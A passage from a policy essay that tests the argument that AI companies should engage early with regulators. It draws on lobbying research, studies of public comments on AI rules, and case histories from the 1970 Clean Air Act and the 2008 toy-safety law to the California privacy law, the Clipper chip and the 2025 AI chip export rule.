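A rival adviser can have a similar effect. Suppose a second adviser also knows the truth and wants the threshold to be lower than the right one by the same amount b. If either adviser exaggerates, their reports won't match. As long as b is below 0.25, the official can in theory learn the exact truth by responding to any disagreement with a threshold that doesn't benefit the exaggerator.

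The second adviser also has to know the truth, but advocacy groups that want stricter rules have mostly not seen a company's internal evaluations. Another frontier developer understands the technology, but it hasn't seen those evaluations either, and it usually also wants low compliance costs. Companies do disagree when a rule would affect them differently, as OpenAI and Anthropic did over the Senate Commerce Committee's bill in September. Officials can probably learn more from those disputes than from a joint industry letter.

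The cheap talk model also covers only one conversation, whereas lobbyists deal with the same people for years. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, note that lying can ruin a lobbyist on Capitol Hill and that attempts to deceive legislators are uncommon. This gives legislators some protection against outright lies, but less against omissions, which are harder to catch.

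### Lobbying as a subsidy

Hall and Deardorff doubted that lobbying is mainly about changing minds. They started from studies, going back to the 1960s, that found lobbyists spend most of their time on legislators who already agree with them. That is odd behavior for someone trying to persuade legislators or buy their votes. The evidence for vote-buying was also weak. One careful study found that farm groups increased their contributions by only $180 per vote during debate on the 1985 farm bill.

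Their explanation is that lobbying is a subsidy. Legislators care about many issues and have very little time or staff for any of them. A lobbyist specializes in a few issues and can give a sympathetic legislator policy analysis, draft language, speeches, and information about how others will vote. A senator quoted in a 1960 book they cite said that lobbyists could explain in half an hour "what it would take me hours to learn through reading and study." This help doesn't change the legislator's opinions, but it lets the legislator get more done on that issue.

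Hall and Deardorff compare lobbyists' help to a matching grant, because the legislator usually has to contribute too. For example, a lobbyist suggests an amendment, the legislator likes it, and an assistant drops other work to develop it with the lobbyist, so the office's own effort shifts toward the lobbyist's issue. If the lobbyist instead hands over a finished speech, the legislator may spend the saved time on something else. Hall and Deardorff predict that lobbyists will help their strongest allies most, seldom approach the uncommitted, and leave their enemies alone. They also predict that legislators will welcome like-minded public interest groups that have no money or votes to offer, because those groups can supply research.

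The theory creates a problem for the engagement argument. The legislator who most needs to know which evaluations work and which would waste money is the one drafting a strict AI bill, and an AI company has the least reason to help that legislator. So rules may be uninformed partly because companies gave their information to someone else, and a company that engages early may improve the drafting of a friendly bill while the unfriendly one stays as bad as it was.

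Hall and Deardorff claim only that the conditions for persuasion are relatively uncommon. Their theory also concerns legislators, who can choose whom to listen to, while an agency has to consider everyone's comments. But lobbyists can reach agencies through legislators. Hall and Miler apply the same idea to oversight, arguing that lobbyists subsidize individual legislators who contest an agency's decisions.

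### What companies put in writing

Most of these conversations are private, but comments to federal agencies are usually public. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined what evidence commenters gave the government about AI. They collected 40 dockets (the public files for proposed rules or requests for information) from ten federal agencies. They kept only dockets that had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance.

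The dockets contained 13,698 comments. Tran and colleagues discarded those shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, along with near-identical letters from mass campaigns and files with little readable text. That left 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract the citations and sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. When they checked the extraction against comments they had labeled by hand, about 80% of the extracted citations were correct.

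A typical business comment had about four citations. At equal length, university comments had 2.40 times as many citations as business comments, and comments from civil society organizations had 2.32 times as many. Government bodies (2.15 times) and trade associations (1.67 times) also cited more than businesses did, and only individuals cited less. The comparison adjusts for length because longer comments contain more citations. It also accounts for differences between dockets and for organizations that comment repeatedly.

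Preprints (papers released before peer review) made up 41.9% of the citations to research. Different types of commenter relied on them to about the same extent once Tran and colleagues controlled for length and organization. Of the distinct preprints, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and some of the others may have been too recent to have completed review.

About half of business comments cited the company's own work, a share that wasn't reliably different from other groups'. Most self-citations (54.8%) came from 38 organizations of various kinds, out of 779 commenters. When businesses cited their own research papers, 64.1% of those citations were to preprints, against 38.5% for universities, though the business figure rests on only 117 citations.

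Tran and colleagues conclude that little evidence supports the idea that comments alone allow information capture, in which firms gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit. They call civil society groups "honest brokers," who widen the range of options before an agency, and businesses "issue advocates," who narrow it. This goes further than the data. An advocacy group can cite twenty papers that all point the same way, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine how commenters used their citations. They also couldn't test whether the evidence influenced anyone, since many of the dockets haven't produced a regulation.

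For step 3, the main limitation is that a citation refers to something already written down, usually in public. If a developer wrote "our model failed this test in a third of our trials," that would be the kind of knowledge Chilukuri had in mind, but it would count as zero citations. The low numbers for business could mean that companies made unsupported assertions, or that they described their own experience and had nothing to cite. Tran and colleagues also left out supplementary attachments, where a company might have put its data. Their business category covers every kind of company, so we can learn little from it about frontier developers in particular.

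The study does show that, in public comments, businesses give officials fewer sources that they can look up, so more of what they submit is probably the kind of unverifiable talk that Crawford and Sobel modeled. Officials seem to want comments with data and technical recommendations, which 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators said they valued in a survey cited by Tran and colleagues. Companies have reason to keep trade secrets out of a public docket, though, so the absence of private information there doesn't mean that they never share it in meetings.

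### Whether comments change rules

Earlier studies of other industries reached a different conclusion about who gives regulators detailed information. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* describes research by Wagner, Barnes and Peters on 90 Environmental Protection Agency proceedings about toxic substances. Regulated firms submitted the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings with officials. Groups representing the people the rules would protect filed only a few general comments.

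Business comments also seem to have had more effect. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, analyzed over 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and other commenters did not, and that business influence grew as the share of business comments rose. These findings are equally consistent with firms knowing useful things and with agencies giving way to pressure, and a study of who got what they asked for can't show which explanation is right.

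More recent work suggests that commenters of any kind change rules less than they might hope. Alexander Love's 2026 study, *Hearing, Not Heeding*, covers 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. As Tran and colleagues summarize it, about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies building a record that will stand up in court.

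The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* is a little more encouraging. It finds that, on rules with large economic effects, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests for clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, but requests for a different policy succeeded significantly less often. Commenting may therefore be enough for a company that mainly wants to know what a rule requires, but it isn't much help to one that thinks the rule is a mistake.

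Even a change that follows a comment may have had another cause. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) broke Environmental Protection Agency rules down into single obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, and matched 70,075 comments to them. The agency revised 69.0% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the others. The difference was smaller and statistically inconclusive when they compared obligations within the same rulemaking. Most of the revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned. Agencies evidently rewrite a great deal on their own, so a firm that credits its comments for every favorable edit overestimates its influence.

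All of these studies begin once there is a proposal to comment on, but the engagement argument calls for industry input earlier than that. A company that has already persuaded an agency to drop an idea, or to write the draft its way, has nothing left to ask for when the comment period opens. Comparing the proposed and final text would miss that company's influence, even though it was close to total.

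## Laws that legislatures passed with little say for the affected firms

An agency has to consider the comments it receives, but a legislature doesn't have to ask for any. If step 3 of the engagement argument is right and officials write worse rules when they lack firms' knowledge, the damage should be easiest to find in statutes that legislators passed in anger or in a hurry. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970, the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 and the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 all have that reputation. Each followed a surge of public attention and passed almost unanimously. But the affected firms had more access than the usual accounts suggest, and legislators trusted industry least when writing the law that was arguably the most successful of the three.

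### A 90% cut by 1975

Congress passed its first air pollution law in 1955 but had achieved little by 1970. The rules then in force limited car exhaust only as far as existing technology allowed. In January 1971 William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), said that "not one grain of dust" had left the air as a direct result of the 1967 act. Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine repeated the remark in a speech printed in the Congressional Record as *The 1970 Clean Air Act* (1973). Both men were defending the 1970 law that replaced the 1967 act, which had been in force for only about three years.

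Muskie, a Democrat, chaired the Senate's Subcommittee on Air and Water Pollution and was the most likely challenger to President Nixon in 1972. *The Making of the Clean Air Act*, by Daniels, Follett and Davis, describes each man trying to outdo the other's proposals when White House polls ranked the environment behind only the Vietnam War and the economy. Nixon's bill aimed to clean up cars by 1980. The subcommittee moved the date to 1975, mainly at the urging of Senator Thomas Eagleton of Missouri.

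The Act required 1975 models to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than the 1970 limits allowed. It required a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. Cars also had to stay within the limits for 50,000 miles, and in 1970 no carmaker had a production model that could do this.

Rules like this are called technology-forcing. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) defines the term as a limit with a deadline that firms can meet only with technology that has worked in experiments or pilots but isn't yet in wide commercial use. The regulator doesn't specify which technology to use. Under the older approach, regulators waited for the technology to reach the market, so a carmaker could put off regulation by not developing it. In the 1950s, for example, a lawyer for Los Angeles County advised that the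 county couldn't require an exhaust device until a satisfactory one was on sale.

### How far the carmakers were shut out

The subcommittee drafted the bill in closed sessions. Leon Billings, its staff director, later recalled about ten men in a room making policy "without the influence of lobbyists." Daniels and colleagues base much of their account on the recollections of Billings, who was proud of the law and spent years telling its story. But their article also describes many meetings with carmakers. Muskie met the heads of the four big American companies and said afterward, "I can understand why the Japanese are beating the hell out of us." Industry representatives also met the senators to argue that the standard wasn't feasible.

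On September 17, 1970, Edward Cole, the president of General Motors, also put the company's case in a letter to Muskie and sent copies to other senators. The letter, printed in the Congressional Record's *National Air Quality Standards Act of 1970* (1970), refers to a meeting between the two men on August 25. Cole wrote that meeting the goals, as far as GM then knew, "simply is not technologically possible within the time frame required." Laboratory cars had achieved very low emissions, but Cole compared them to moon rockets, which engineers build by hand, one at a time.

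Cole also said GM expected to meet a milder federal proposal for 1975, which would cut hydrocarbons by 95% and carbon monoxide by 86% compared with cars that had no emission controls. Muskie's bill required cuts of 98% and 97.5%, so the milder standard would have allowed more than five times as much carbon monoxide. Cole wanted Congress to let the health secretary decide whether the technology existed, which would have restored much of the old system.

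The industry also had allies elsewhere in Washington. When House and Senate negotiators met to reconcile their bills, Nixon's officials privately encouraged the House side to resist the 1975 deadline. The House negotiators proposed allowing unlimited extensions, but they gave in when Muskie refused to go beyond the one-year extension already in the Senate bill. The carmakers' allies had little room to fight in public. Time reported in 1970 that Senator Robert Griffin of Michigan, a staunch supporter of the industry, made only a nominal protest and then voted for the bill.

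The carmakers were absent from the drafting sessions, but senators knew their objections and, with some reason, chose not to believe them. *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979) reports that carmakers told California in March 1964 that they couldn't install exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. In June the state certified four devices, three of them catalytic converters from outside suppliers. By August the carmakers had found that they could install their own controls on 1966 models. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest manufacturers, alleging that they had conspired to delay emission controls.

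Private remarks and leaked documents further damaged the industry's credibility. Thomas Jorling, the subcommittee's Republican counsel, recalled that a GM technical employee followed him into the restroom during one tense meeting and told him, "We can build whatever you tell us to build." Others anonymously mailed the subcommittee internal documents that contradicted the companies' public positions. These stories come from a staff member who favored the law, but they help explain why Cole's letter changed so little. In the cheap talk model's terms, senators expected the industry to say "impossible" whether or not it was true, so they learned almost nothing from the claim.

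The industry was also divided over the Act. Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, supported it. According to Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*, Myers argued that individual buyers wouldn't pay extra for cleaner cars, so government had to shape the market.

### Whether they were right

The carmakers were right about the deadline, and even the bill's supporters had doubts about whether it could be met. Senator John Sherman Cooper of Kentucky, the senior Republican on the full committee, said in an article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1970), "I don't suppose anyone knows exactly whether they can make it or not." Cooper had proposed the one-year extension, and he pointed out that companies could always come back to Congress.

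In the spring of 1972, five manufacturers applied for an extension of the deadline to meet the 1975 emission limits. To get it, they had to show that they had tried in good faith to comply and that the technology wasn't available. The EPA gathered data on 500 test cars, some of it by subpoena from other carmakers and from suppliers of emission controls. Only one car met the limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, and none had run for 50,000 miles, according to the appeals court opinion in the case that followed, *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (Leventhal, 1973). The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to study the question, also found that the technology was not yet available, but thought the larger companies might still meet the limits on time under certain conditions.

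Ruckelshaus denied the companies' request for an extra year that May, after adjusting their test results to predict how 1975 cars would perform. The court sent the decision back, and in April 1973 he granted the extra year but set interim standards. By June his acting successor, Robert Fri, had told Muskie that meeting the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits was feasible.

The EPA and Congress postponed the limits again in 1974 and 1975, and Congress rewrote the schedule in 1977. The table compares the original limits, which Dexter lists in grams per mile, with what happened.

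| Pollutant | 1970 limit | Limit under the Act | Model year due | Model year in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 4.1 | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 34 | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, with some waivers |
| Nitrogen oxides | none | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994, after a limit of 1.0 from 1981 |

For two of the three pollutants, the full standard took effect at about the time Nixon's bill had proposed. But the stricter deadline meant that manufacturers had to do a great deal in the meantime. No 1974 model had a catalytic converter, and more than 80% of 1975 models did, by the National Research Council's figures. A 1980 deadline might have slipped as well. Eagleton had said in the closed sessions that Congress might well amend the date within a few years, but that without one the work would drag on to the end of the century.

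The companies were much less reliable in judging what was possible at all. In early 1975 GM's vice president for environmental affairs called the three-way converter, which treats all three pollutants at once, "a theoretical possibility." In 1976 a Volvo with one met the limits originally set for that year, including the nitrogen oxide limit, in a certification test. Dexter credits catalyst manufacturers with the core technology. Volvo and Saab adopted the converter early because high costs in Sweden were hurting their American sales and they wanted a technical advantage.

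This is the best evidence against step 3. Congress overruled the largest affected firms on a technical question, and cars became much cleaner. The firms with the most useful knowledge included suppliers that stood to profit from a strict rule. If "industry input" had meant only the views of GM, Ford and Chrysler, Congress would have heard that complying was impossible.

California also pushed the carmakers, and Ann Carlson, a law professor who has written a book on Los Angeles smog, argues in Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* that catalysts would have developed more slowly without that pressure. The federal Act's deadlines for clean air in every region were a serious failure, because Los Angeles had no realistic way to meet them. Under a court order, Ruckelshaus announced a plan to take 80% of the cars there off the road. He expected Congress to provide relief,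 and later said that it did. Lawmakers didn't need carmakers' private data to avoid this mistake, since anyone familiar with Los Angeles could have pointed it out.

Congress could demand lower exhaust emissions without knowing how to achieve them because laboratories can measure emissions in grams per mile. AI regulation mostly lacks such measurements, and there is none for whether a frontier model is safe. Before a law could require a 90% cut in a model's dangerousness, someone would have to define a unit for it, and legislators would probably need the developers' help.

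### Toys, books and small motorcycles

The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 is a better example of the kind of failure that step 3 predicts. In the summer of 2007, companies recalled millions of Chinese-made toys, many because of lead paint. RC2 recalled about 1.5 million Thomas & Friends wooden trains and parts, and Mattel, the largest American toymaker, announced several recalls. Lead can damage a child's brain, and ordinary shops had been selling the toys. Congress passed the act the following summer, by 424 votes to 1 in the House and 89 to 3 in the Senate.

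Federal rules already limited lead in paint. The new law also limited lead in every accessible part of any product designed mainly for children aged 12 or under. The limit was 600 parts per million from February 2009, then 300 from that August, and eventually 100 if that proved feasible. Manufacturers had to have their products tested by an approved outside laboratory and certify that the products complied.

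Two provisions caused most of the trouble. First, the lead limits applied to anything on sale, including goods that had been legal when a shop bought them. Second, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which enforces the law, could exempt a material only if neither normal use nor foreseeable abuse would cause a child to absorb "any lead." Almost nothing containing lead could pass that test, however small the risk.

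Small producers struggled most with testing. If a laboratory charges $500 to test a design, that adds one cent to the price of each toy in a run of 50,000, but $10 to each toy in a run of 50. Someone who carved wooden animals at home and often changed the designs could spend more on tests than the toys earned.

The commission explained in January 2009 that second-hand shops didn't have to test their stock but still couldn't sell anything over the lead limit. Shopkeepers couldn't tell by looking whether a zipper contained lead, so some stopped selling children's goods. Older printing inks could also contain lead. The commission had no objection to ordinary children's books printed after 1985, but libraries and used bookshops didn't know what to do with older ones.

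Dealers stopped selling small motorcycles and all-terrain vehicles made for children because some of their metal parts contained more lead than the law allowed. The commission then worried that children would ride adult machines instead, which are much more likely to kill them. In this case the law left both the companies and the public worse off.

The commission postponed most of the testing requirements in January 2009, less than two weeks before they were due to take effect, and later extended the delay. Congress amended the law in August 2011. The amendment exempted most used children's products from the lead limits and ordinary books from outside testing, gave small manufacturers some relief, and created a more workable exception for parts that need lead. It kept the strictest lead limit, 100 parts per million, but applied it only to newly made goods.

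Congress wrote the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 with some input from industry. Mattel's chief executive, Robert Eckert, testified in September 2007. The House passed its first version that December, eight months before the final law, so firms had time to lobby. The toy industry's main trade association had called for mandatory testing, which could restore parents' confidence and which large companies were already doing to some extent. The law let a manufacturer test products in its own laboratory if the Consumer Product Safety Commission was satisfied that management couldn't influence the results. Mattel, whose recalls had helped prompt the law, obtained that approval for several of its laboratories in 2009.

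Librarians and the people who ran home workshops and thrift stores took no part in shaping the law, and many of them didn't know that a law about toxic toys would apply to them. The Handmade Toy Alliance, which campaigned for small makers, formed only after the law had passed. The large companies that did take part had little reason to raise these problems, because a fixed testing cost hurts their smallest competitors most.

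Congress could have learned that libraries own old books without seeing any company's confidential data. A legislative assistant could have found this out with a few telephone calls, so this failure supports wider consultation more than it supports early meetings with the largest firms.

### A privacy law in a week

The problem with California's privacy law was instead a lack of time. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, had spent about $3 million promoting a ballot initiative, a proposed law that voters approve or reject directly. It had enough signatures to appear on the November 2018 ballot. Mactaggart offered to withdraw it if the legislature passed an acceptable privacy law by June 28, the last day he could do so.

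On June 21, legislators replaced the text of AB 375, a stalled bill about internet providers, with a general privacy law. Both houses passed it unanimously on June 28, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it the same day. The law gave Californians the right to find out what personal information a business held about them, to have much of it deleted, and to stop the business from selling it.

The California legislature rushed the California Consumer Privacy Act through without proper public discussion, as technology companies often say, but the companies had a strong reason to let it happen. The alternative was a ballot initiative that would have let consumers sue over a much wider range of violations, and Google, AT&T, Verizon, Comcast and Facebook had each given $200,000 to a campaign against it. The final law allowed private lawsuits only for certain data breaches and left the rest to the state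 attorney general. If voters had passed the initiative, the legislature would also have needed a 70% vote in each house to amend it. The legislature could amend an ordinary statute by majority vote, and the companies could lobby for changes before the law took effect in 2020.

The hurry led to drafting errors. One provision let a business charge different prices to people who used their privacy rights, if the difference reflected the value "provided to the consumer by the consumer's data." This made little sense, because the data is valuable to the business. In 2019, legislators changed "provided to the consumer" to "provided to the business." They also corrected a garbled sentence about which public, anonymous and combined data the law covered.

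The law's scope caused other problems. Under one of several tests, it applied to a business that handled the information of 50,000 consumers, households or devices a year. A website that recorded a new device for each visit could reach that number with 137 visitors a day, so the law could cover small businesses as well as technology giants. Because "consumer" meant any California resident, the law also covered companies' own employees, whose personnel files raise different questions from advertising data.

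California's legislature passed the first corrections to the California Consumer Privacy Act within about two months of passing the law in June 2018. Governor Jerry Brown signed them that September, and they also delayed enforcement. The corrections came quickly partly because everyone involved in June knew the text would need repairs. More amendments followed in 2019, including a temporary exemption for most employee data.

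Mactaggart, however, worried that companies would use later amendments to weaken the law, and went back to the voters with Proposition 24. It passed in November 2020 with about 56% of the vote, creating a dedicated privacy agency and adding new rights. It also raised the threshold from 50,000 to 100,000 consumers or households and stopped counting devices. The companies had accepted the rushed statute two years earlier partly because it would be easy to change. Proposition 24 made changes in their favor harder by allowing the legislature to amend the law only in ways that further its purpose.

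### Three laws side by side

| Law | Why firms had little say | Who was absent | Main error | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act Amendments, 1970 | Senators distrusted the carmakers | Carmakers, but only from the drafting sessions | Deadlines that companies and cities couldn't meet | Just over 2 years to the first extension, nearly 7 to a new schedule |
| Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, 2008 | Small firms didn't know the law would affect them | Home workshops, second-hand shops, libraries | Limits on existing stock, with almost no exceptions | 3 years |
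| California Consumer Privacy Act, 2018 | One week to pass the bill | Most businesses outside technology and telecommunications | Garbled clauses and a low threshold | 3 months for the first corrections, over 2 years for the threshold |

Officials heard from the largest companies in all three cases. A frontier developer that fears being "left out" is therefore closer to GM's position than to that of a thrift store in 2008. Officials know who it is and what it wants, and its harder problem is getting them to believe it. A small AI developer has more to fear from the 2008 pattern, in which a law aimed at famous companies applies to everyone and the famous companies help settle the details.

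How long a repair took also depended on more than the size of the mistake, because legislatures tend to fix what organized groups complain about. Carmakers could win a delay whether or not they needed all of it, while legislatures might never correct an error that harmed scattered members of the public. The 1970 Act would look like the worst of the three laws if they were judged by their number of amendments.

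A more serious problem with using these cases is that people remember them because they are striking. Laws that legislators wrote without the affected firms and that worked without incident get little attention, as do laws that companies helped write but that achieved very little. The 1967 air pollution law, which deferred to what was technically feasible, may belong to the latter group, but it is known mainly as the failure that preceded the 1970 law.

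The three laws are also nearly useless as a test of step 2, in which public pressure leads to legislation, because only laws that passed were selected. A fair test would have to include bills that died, such as the 2017 version of AB 375.

Three famous laws can't show how often excluding firms makes laws worse. To find that out, a researcher would need to draw statutes at random, record which firms legislators consulted before the text was final, and have people who didn't know who was consulted judge the results. Even then, the comparison could be skewed, because legislators may consult more on difficult subjects, where mistakes are more likely anyway. But the 1970 Act does rule out the strong version of step 3, in which a legislature that overrides an industry's technical advice can expect a bad law.

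## Government technology rules drafted in secret: the Clipper chip and the AI chip export rule

When legislators wrote the clean air, product safety and privacy laws, the public was alarmed and the largest companies knew roughly what was coming. Officials can also leave firms out because a subject is classified or because they think there is no time, and then the public may not be paying attention until the rules are announced. The Clinton administration worked this way on the Clipper chip, a 1993 plan for telephone encryption that the police could unlock. The Biden administration did much the same with the AI diffusion rule, its January 2025 limits on exports of AI chips and models. Hardly anyone outside the government wanted Clipper phones, and the Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule before companies had to comply. Secrecy was probably not the main reason for either failure.

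### How Clipper worked

In the early 1990s the police could listen to almost any telephone call if they had a warrant. Cheap encryption threatened to change that. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, designed a chip that would scramble calls but let the government unscramble them. It relied on key escrow, in which someone other than the user keeps a copy of the key:

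1. Each chip had its own secret key. Officials split a copy in two and gave the halves to two different agencies.
2. At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a temporary key and used it to scramble the conversation.
3. The chip also sent a short block of data containing its serial number and the temporary key, which it had locked with its own secret key.
4. Police with legal authority for a wiretap used the serial number to request both halves of the chip's key. With those they could unlock the temporary key, and then the call.

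Neither agency could listen in by itself. The NSA kept the encryption algorithm classified, so manufacturers had to buy sealed chips and couldn't write a software version.

### What companies heard, and when

According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2005), a classified presidential directive authorized Clipper on April 15, 1993, and the White House announced it the next day. AT&T knew about the chip before the announcement. It had already designed a secure telephone, and Gizmodo's *The Short Life and Humiliating Death of the Clipper Chip* (2023) reports that the company scrapped its original model for one with Clipper after the government lobbied it. The White House said the attorney general would soon buy several thousand of the new devices, so AT&T had at least one large customer.

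Other companies got much less. Officials said in the questions and answers issued with the *White House announcement on encryption* (1993) that they had briefed members of Congress and industry leaders on the decisions.

President Clinton also ordered a broad review of encryption policy that day, with industry taking part, but the government had already chosen Clipper. A coalition of more than 50 members, mostly communications and computer companies and their associations, wrote to Clinton that December and pointed out that the review had begun just as the administration unveiled Clipper. McCandlish (1993) circulated the letter online.

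Officials did consult a good deal after the announcement. In their own account from February 1994, which Godwin (1994) reposted, they mention extensive discussions with Congress, industry and privacy groups, and formal public comment on the proposed standard. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also asked outside experts to examine the secret algorithm. In an interim report in July 1993, the experts supported the proposal, according to the privacy group EPIC.

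NIST received about 320 comments on the standard, and only two were favorable. The administration adopted it anyway on February 4, 1994. Unlike the diffusion rule, Clipper had a comment period before it became official, but the comments made little difference.

### Why Clipper failed

Companies worried most about foreign sales. The December letter asked for a policy that would let American businesses compete in the growing international market for encryption, and a foreign bank had little reason to buy a telephone if the US government held the keys. The system also required special hardware, which was a problem for software companies. Cryptographers objected to the secret algorithm because they normally trust a design only after many people have tried and failed to break it.

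In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a weakness in the escrow system that let someone use the chip's strong encryption while preventing the police from unlocking it. NIST's outside experts had examined the algorithm, but the flaw Blaze found was in a part of the design that the government had not asked them to review.

Clipper was voluntary, and Gizmodo recounts that businesses boycotted it. The digital rights group EFF considers the proposal to have been dead by 1996. Historians disagree about why it failed. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a study of the policy's failure, lists four possible causes: public knowledge of cryptography, constitutional challenges, conflict with Congress, and industry's fears about its growth abroad. It also cites a 2003 argument that Congress would have ended Clipper if the White House had not.

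The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study requested by Congress, directly tested the case for secrecy. Thirteen of the sixteen committee members obtained security clearances and heard classified briefings. They concluded that the country could reasonably debate encryption policy without classified information. The classified material mattered for particular operations, but people didn't need it to understand the policy or decide what direction it should take.

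The committee wanted the executive branch and Congress to make encryption policy through open public discussion. It suggested that the government try escrowed encryption for its own purposes, but not promote it aggressively while so much about it was unproven.

Earlier consultation could have fixed parts of Clipper. Outside cryptographers with access to the whole design would probably have found Blaze's flaw before the government adopted the standard. Privacy groups would have objected that the two agencies holding the keys, NIST and the Treasury Department, both belonged to the executive branch, as the FBI does. But the companies objected mainly to the government's keys, and without the keys the police had no use for Clipper, so serious early talks would most likely have ended the project sooner. That assumes officials would have listened, but they ignored 318 unfavorable comments.

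Companies had a commercial interest in saying that nobody would buy Clipper phones, just as the carmakers did in telling Congress that clean engines were impossible. Because Clipper was voluntary, the government could test the companies' claim by putting the phones on sale, a test that officials can't run on a mandatory rule.

### Three groups of countries

The AI diffusion rule was mandatory and covered nearly the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, had restricted advanced chip sales to China since October 2022. Chinese companies got around the restrictions by buying through subsidiaries in other countries. The bureau also worried that other countries could train powerful models themselves, or store American ones insecurely. It therefore required a license to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions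 that depended on the destination.

| Destination | Advanced AI chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|
| United States and 18 allies and partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan | Few new limits for companies based there, if buyers certified that they met certain conditions | No license needed for companies based there, with security conditions |
| Macau and countries under US arms embargoes, including China | Existing strict controls stayed | License required, normally refused |
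| Everywhere else | License required above a small yearly amount, with a cap for each country | License required, normally refused, unless the recipient was based in an allied country |

The bureau measured chips by total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. A country in the last group could import 790 million units of processing performance through 2027, or roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The cap could double if that country's government promised to protect the chips. Data center companies that passed a security review could import more, with a limit in each country that rose from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027. The bureau set these limits to stay about a year behind the computing clusters it expected the most advanced models to need.

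American cloud companies with the broadest approval had to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States. They could put no more than 25% outside the allied group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside the group.

The rule also created the first export control on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Someone who steals them can run the model and more easily remove its safeguards. The control covered closed models (ones whose developers don't publish the weights) trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less capable than the best open one, because anyone could already download a model at least as good. Foreign customers could still use American models over the internet.

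### Who knew about the chip rule

Nvidia, which made most of the world's AI chips, attacked the rule on the day it came out, calling it a "200+ page regulatory morass, drafted in secret and without proper legislative review." The complaint about secrecy is stronger than the one about legislative review, which is weak because Congress doesn't normally review an agency's rule before the agency publishes it.

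Trade groups had learned of the plan in December 2024, according to a letter to President Biden published by NFTC (2025), an association of companies that trade abroad. They complained that the government had not first issued a proposed rule or consulted industry and academia. The Semiconductor Industry Association's president said in *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025) that the government was rushing the rule out "without any meaningful input from industry." Heise's *New export restrictions* reports that a technology trade group whose members include Amazon, Google, Intel and Microsoft also sent a letter warning about further restrictions. The big companies thus had a few weeks' unofficial warning, but nobody had asked for their views on a draft.

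The bureau had consulted widely inside the government. In the rule, it describes a year of work with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies, and mentions technical experts but does not identify any company. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, also calls the rule the product of a broad interagency process. The bureau could learn a lot from that process about smuggling and foreign armies, but less about how a cloud company decides where to build.

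The bureau described the delay before compliance in the rule as time for companies to study the text and comment. It also scheduled a public briefing for January 15, two days after the release. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) docket lists 67 comments, about a fifth as many as Clipper received. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) accepted in its comments that export controls were an important tool for national security.

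### Why export controls skip notice and comment

An exemption in the 2018 export control law let the bureau skip notice and comment. The Export Administration Act of 1979 had a similar exemption, though Congress later added that it wanted proposed rules and meaningful comment where practicable.

The main practical argument for the exemption is that buyers would stockpile chips before a rule took effect. Suppose the bureau proposed in January to ban sales of a chip to some country, took comments for 60 days and finished the rule in October. Buyers would have nine months to order as many chips as they could get, and the ban would hardly affect them until those chips became obsolete. This is a realistic worry. In 2023 Chinese internet companies ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, partly because they expected tighter American controls.

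A second argument for secrecy is that officials may rely on intelligence they can't publish, such as how they know that a company in Singapore is a front for one in China. Companies may also use early access to weaken a rule. In December 2024, a month before the diffusion rule, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China complained about loopholes in another set of chip controls. The committee's *Letter to Commerce Secretary on Dangerous Loopholes in New Export Control Rules* (2024) blamed them on the chip industry's influence over the bureau. Within about six weeks, the bureau was also accused of not listening to chip companies at all.

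But companies often get warning anyway. The Chinese buyers of 2023 didn't need an official notice, and the American trade groups knew about the diffusion rule in December. When plans leak, well-connected firms can prepare, while everyone else loses the chance to point out mistakes. Secret evidence doesn't necessarily justify withholding a rule's draft text, and the 1996 encryption committee's members with security clearances had found that a policy debate could proceed without such evidence. Congress evidently thinks export controls can sometimes be compatible with a comment period, because the 2018 law requires one when the government identifies "emerging and foundational" technologies to control.

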